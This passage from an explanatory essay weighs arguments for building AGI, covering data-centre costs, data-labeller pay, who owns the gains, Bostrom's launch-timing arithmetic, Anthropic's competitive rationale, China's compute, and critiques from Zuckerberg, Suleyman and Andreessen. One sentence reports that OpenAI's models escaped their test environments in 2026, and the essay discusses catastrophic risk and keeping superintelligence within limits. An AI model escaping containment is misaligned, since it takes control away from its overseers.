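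But the grid that serves Ohio, northern Illinois and all or part of eleven other states had run short of spare capacity. It holds auctions to secure enough power stations. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres were responsible for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the auction for 2025–26. Customers across the region pay that cost, whether or not they use AI. Voters in Ohio therefore had good reason to connect data centres with their bills, although the monitor's figure covers all data centres, not only those that train or run AI.

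Data centres' water use can be a large problem locally, even though it is a small one nationally. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to The Oregonian. This was before ChatGPT, so the present AI boom did not cause it, but it shows how much of a town's water one large customer can use. The city had gone to court to keep the figures secret. Residents need such figures before they can agree to the burden, and publishing them before construction would cost the companies very little.

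Trapnell notes that data centres also bring communities investment, jobs and property tax. In the Ipsos survey, 49% of people thought AI's potential benefits outweighed its environmental harm and 39% disagreed. These overall figures don't address the complaint that the people who benefit often live far from those who have to hear the noise.

### Data workers

Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay a contractor $12.50 an hour for labelling abusive material in Kenya, and that the contractor's workers took home no more than $2 an hour. The contractor had other costs, but the gap suggests that OpenAI could have required better pay and counselling without spending much more.

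Labs increasingly need doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult questions and judge the answers. In 2025 Mercor, which recruits such experts, said it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. In September 2025 Wired reported that contractors rating answers from Google's AI earned between $18 and $32 an hour, and that some were paid much less than others for the same job. It also reported that more than 200 had lost their jobs amid a dispute over conditions. But workers in poorer countries still handle disturbing material. A 2025 report by Equidem, a labour rights group, recorded dozens of cases of serious psychological harm among data labellers and content moderators interviewed in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya.

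AI companies share responsibility for the harm this work does because they created the demand for it. Workers accept the low wages because of poverty that the companies did not cause, and some would be worse off if the jobs disappeared. That is a reason to improve the jobs, but it does not justify leaving people who look at images of abuse all day without proper care.

### Who would own the gains?

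Few people own the companies building AGI. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic, but the richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, according to the Federal Reserve. In a YouGov poll reported by TechRadar, Americans expected high earners and technology giants to benefit and low-paid workers to be at risk.

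The companies have a good reply based on history. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Most of the rest went to customers, because competitors copied the inventions and prices fell. Downloadable models make a similar outcome more likely for AI, since a company can't charge much for something that a rival gives away.

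But most of the customers Nordhaus wrote about still had wages. Suppose AI saves a translator $2,000 a year on legal advice, tutoring and software. She is better off if she keeps her $50,000-a-year job, but far worse off if AI replaces her. AGI, as most of its builders define it, could do most paid jobs.

The fall in labour's share of American income is consistent with the fear that owners are gaining most, but it does not show that machines are replacing people. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of gross domestic income, putting the year on course for the lowest share since records began in 1929. However, the share had been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots, and economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. The share can also fall without any worker losing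 income. For example, if workers earn $50 of every $100 and the AI boom adds $5 to profits while wages stay the same, labour's share drops to 47.6%.

Governments could share the gains from AGI through taxes, public ownership or payments to every citizen. Lazar and Pascal suggest a "public option", meaning publicly funded AI development alongside private efforts, though they admit it would need far more money than existing programmes. Any of these could work if voters could insist on it. At present workers can also strike or resign, which gives them some power even when the party they support is out of office. If AGI did their jobs, they would lose that power and depend on their votes for a share of what it produced.

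## What is the case for building AGI despite these objections?

A goal can be loosely defined, oversold and chosen by too few people, and still be worth pursuing if enough lives depend on it, so people who want to build AGI do not have to refute every criticism. Defenders of AGI argue that people will die if it is delayed, and that less careful companies would build it if the careful ones stopped. Some have also restated the goal to address the objections.

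### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), who did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will soon die without it. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

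His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would then give people 56 more years on average (4% of 1,400), which is still more than 40. In this model, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

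Bostrom then considers how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. A rough version of his calculation assumes that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year and that a year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Risk of catastrophe if launched now | Chance of surviving a launch now | Chance of surviving a year's wait and then a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
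| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% |

On these assumptions, people should launch once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about one in five. If safety work went more slowly, they should accept a higher risk, because waiting would gain them less. In most of Bostrom's results, the best delay is less than ten years.

The world has about 8.2 billion people, and about 62 million die each year. Delaying AGI would save 410 million lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by five percentage points. That is about as many as die in 6.6 years, so the delay would be worthwhile if it were shorter than that, even if AGI would have prevented every death in the meantime.

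However, AGI might not end ordinary death. Most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AGI could cure their illnesses but not ageing, and gave each of them ten more years. A catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. Measured in years of life, the same five percentage points would then justify a delay of about 26 years.

The calculation also assumes that delay reduces the risk. A delay that reduced the risk by only one percentage point would be worth just 1.3 years of deaths, and if researchers learned nothing during the delay, every year of it would be a pure loss. Bostrom lists ways a pause could even increase the danger. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or secret military projects, and if chips kept improving, progress could be explosive when the pause ended.

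He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying until AGI works, then waiting months or perhaps a few years before deploying it widely. But this depends on whether researchers can contain the system while they study it, and OpenAI's models got out of their test environments in 2026.

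Finally, the calculation counts only people already alive, whereas Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" also counted future people and put safety far ahead of speed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", referring to counting only the living. The paper does not endorse any policy, but Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised its message as "we should go for it".

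The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a single AGI launch would affect all 8.2 billion people whether or not they consent, and their interests differ. By the same rough arithmetic, a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying this year is about 0.07%, should want to wait until the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. Someone in their late eighties with a 10% chance of dying this year should accept a risk of about 50%.

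Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He argues that a policy giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also notes that what people say they want may differ from what would benefit them. That is a reason to explain the choice to them, but it does not entitle a laboratory to decide for them.

### Would less careful companies build it anyway?

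Anthropic builds advanced AI mainly because it thinks powerful AI is probably coming whether or not the company takes part. It calls its position a "calculated bet" that it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The company also argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to those models.

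Whether the bet is a good one depends on how much another competitor speeds up the race. Suppose a careless company's AGI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful company's a 10% chance. If the careful company enters and has a 40% chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 20% to 16%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and raises each one's risk by a quarter, the overall risk goes back up to 20%.

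The history of the labs makes that second possibility hard to dismiss. In 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if people were going to build human-level AI anyway, it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic because they wanted a more careful company. Each new lab gave the existing ones another rival. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, but no frontier lab has yet stepped aside for another.

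Defenders of the race to build AGI often name China as the rival that would not stop. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) tests how close China is by estimating the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could use, and then how many chips were running. Their best estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 14 times as much computing capacity.

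Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the American site already had 1,475,000 in late November 2026, and lists Anthropic among the site's users.

Comparing two sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts total data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. These totals don't measure chip quality. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, equivalent to about a million H100s this year, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews. That is about 12 times the capacity of the Huawei site.

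China's shortage of advanced chips should last for some time. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The gap between the models is a better measure of the race. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. If so, the American labs could probably pause together for a few months without losing their lead, but not for ten years unless China paused too. A pause by the leaders might also slow their followers, some of whom train their models on answers from American models.

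Anthropic's closest rivals are American, so one government could impose the same rules on all of them. Competition is therefore a better argument for common rules than for any one lab speeding up. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company told investors it would let outside evaluators in voluntarily but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

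### Is Anthropic careful enough?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It also says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that it is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

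The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI; Guillaume Verdon, who wants to build it as fast as possible; and Émile Torres, who has attacked the beliefs of both. Their agreement shows that people with very different goals distrust Anthropic, but they have no common plan for what should happen instead.

Racing toward something one has warned against is not necessarily hypocritical, since someone might join a race to influence it. The more serious accusations are about what Anthropic did after it joined. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports the center's charges that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and in February dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

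Anthropic changed its policy on the grounds that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The change is consistent with its original bet but also weakens it. If Anthropic's reason to compete is that it takes more care than its rivals, every safeguard it gives up to keep up with them removes part of that reason. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

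Outside ratings give Anthropic some support. It came first in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic's grade was only a C+ and that no company earned an A in any category. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, also signed the statement against Anthropic, which is consistent with the ranking because the best company in a poor field can still be unsafe.

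Mistral, the French company that came last in the index, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises developers who publish their models. Mistral considers it risky to let "a handful of companies" decide in private what is safe for everybody else.

To accept Anthropic's argument, the public must also trust whoever controls the company. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the founders can run the company indefinitely and, together with employees, overrule the trust that is supposed to protect its mission. Founders who care about safety might use that power to resist shareholders who want faster releases, but the public could not remove them if they used it badly.

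### Personal and humanist superintelligence

In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on "a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give everyone a superintelligent assistant that understood their goals and helped achieve them.

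Zuckerberg thus concedes that it matters who controls the technology, and that people might not want a future in which machines do all the work. But giving everyone an assistant does not give them control over it, because Meta would still design it, run it and decide how it could change. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it would also have a reason to use the assistant's data on people's goals to sell them things. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published. That is sensible if some are dangerous, but it leaves the choice with Meta.

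Personal assistants would also not settle conflicts between their owners. If two families want the same house, a superintelligent assistant might help each negotiate better, but only one family can live there.

Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, concedes more to the critics in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025). He rejects the idea of a race to AGI and wants systems that always serve people and tend to specialise in particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. These systems would be "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits" rather than have unlimited autonomy.

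This comes close to the well-scoped systems that Gebru and Torres recommend, and it makes progress easier to test. Suleyman cites a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. Those doctors worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines, so the result does not show how the system would compare with a doctor in a hospital. But other researchers can run a fairer test, which they could not do for the claim that a machine will benefit humanity.

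It is unclear why Suleyman calls the system he proposes superintelligence. A program that surpassed every doctor at diagnosis but could do little else would not meet the usual definition. If it could do nearly everything better than people, its makers would need a reliable way to keep it within limits, and he acknowledges that nobody has one yet. He wants control to come before capability, which is similar to one of the conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, but he does not propose a public vote on whether to build superintelligence.

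### The techno-optimist defence

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and argues that slowing it down will lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he describes as "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas includes existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid a serious possible harm even before they have proof of it.

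Andreessen says he is not a utopian, because he expects people to remain flawed whatever technology they have. He in turn accuses the critics of elitism, describing credentialed experts who interfere in other people's lives without suffering the consequences of their mistakes. He would rather let markets decide, since customers can refuse a product they dislike, and he cites Nordhaus's estimate that an invention's makers keep little of its value.

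He is right that caution can cause deaths. A regulator who delays an effective drug for a year may cause deaths that nobody traces to the delay, while people notice the victims of a drug approved too soon. But that is a reason to count both kinds of death, and in the manifesto he counts only those caused by delay. If preventing a useful AI is murder, releasing an AI that kills people should be considered at least as serious.

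Markets also protect customers better than they protect bystanders, who cannot opt out of the effects of an AI-designed virus or a collapse in wages. People can believe in technology without sharing Andreessen's politics. Left futurists share much of his optimism but want public action to spread the benefits.

### Defences that undermine each other

Some of these arguments weaken others when a company uses them together. A lab cannot consistently tell regulators that restricting it would lead to millions of deaths by delaying cures, and tell critics that it has no influence over the pace of development. If rivals would build AGI at about the same time anyway, the lab's withdrawal would delay few cures. But if its withdrawal would cause a long delay, stopping would make a difference, and the extra time might make AGI safer.

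Andreessen's and Anthropic's views of the danger are also incompatible. Anthropic justifies joining the race by arguing that careless builders could cause a catastrophe, while Andreessen treats that fear as an enemy of progress. The world does not need a specially careful lab if he is right, whereas Anthropic's argument implies that investors who share his attitude are part of the danger the company says it exists to reduce.

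Bostrom tries to reconcile urgency with caution by proposing to move quickly at first and pause later, but the pause requires a leader who is far enough ahead to stop. He notes that any current lead is only a few months, so a company acting alone could not pause for the years he recommends in some scenarios. It would also have to stop just when its investors expected the largest profits. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A longer pause would need an agreement among the labs or their governments, and if they can reach one, competition no longer forces them to race.

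Suleyman's medical systems could also weaken Bostrom's case for urgency. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, since most people alive now could expect to live that long. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but a lab that believed specialised AI could achieve it would have a strong reason to build that AI first.
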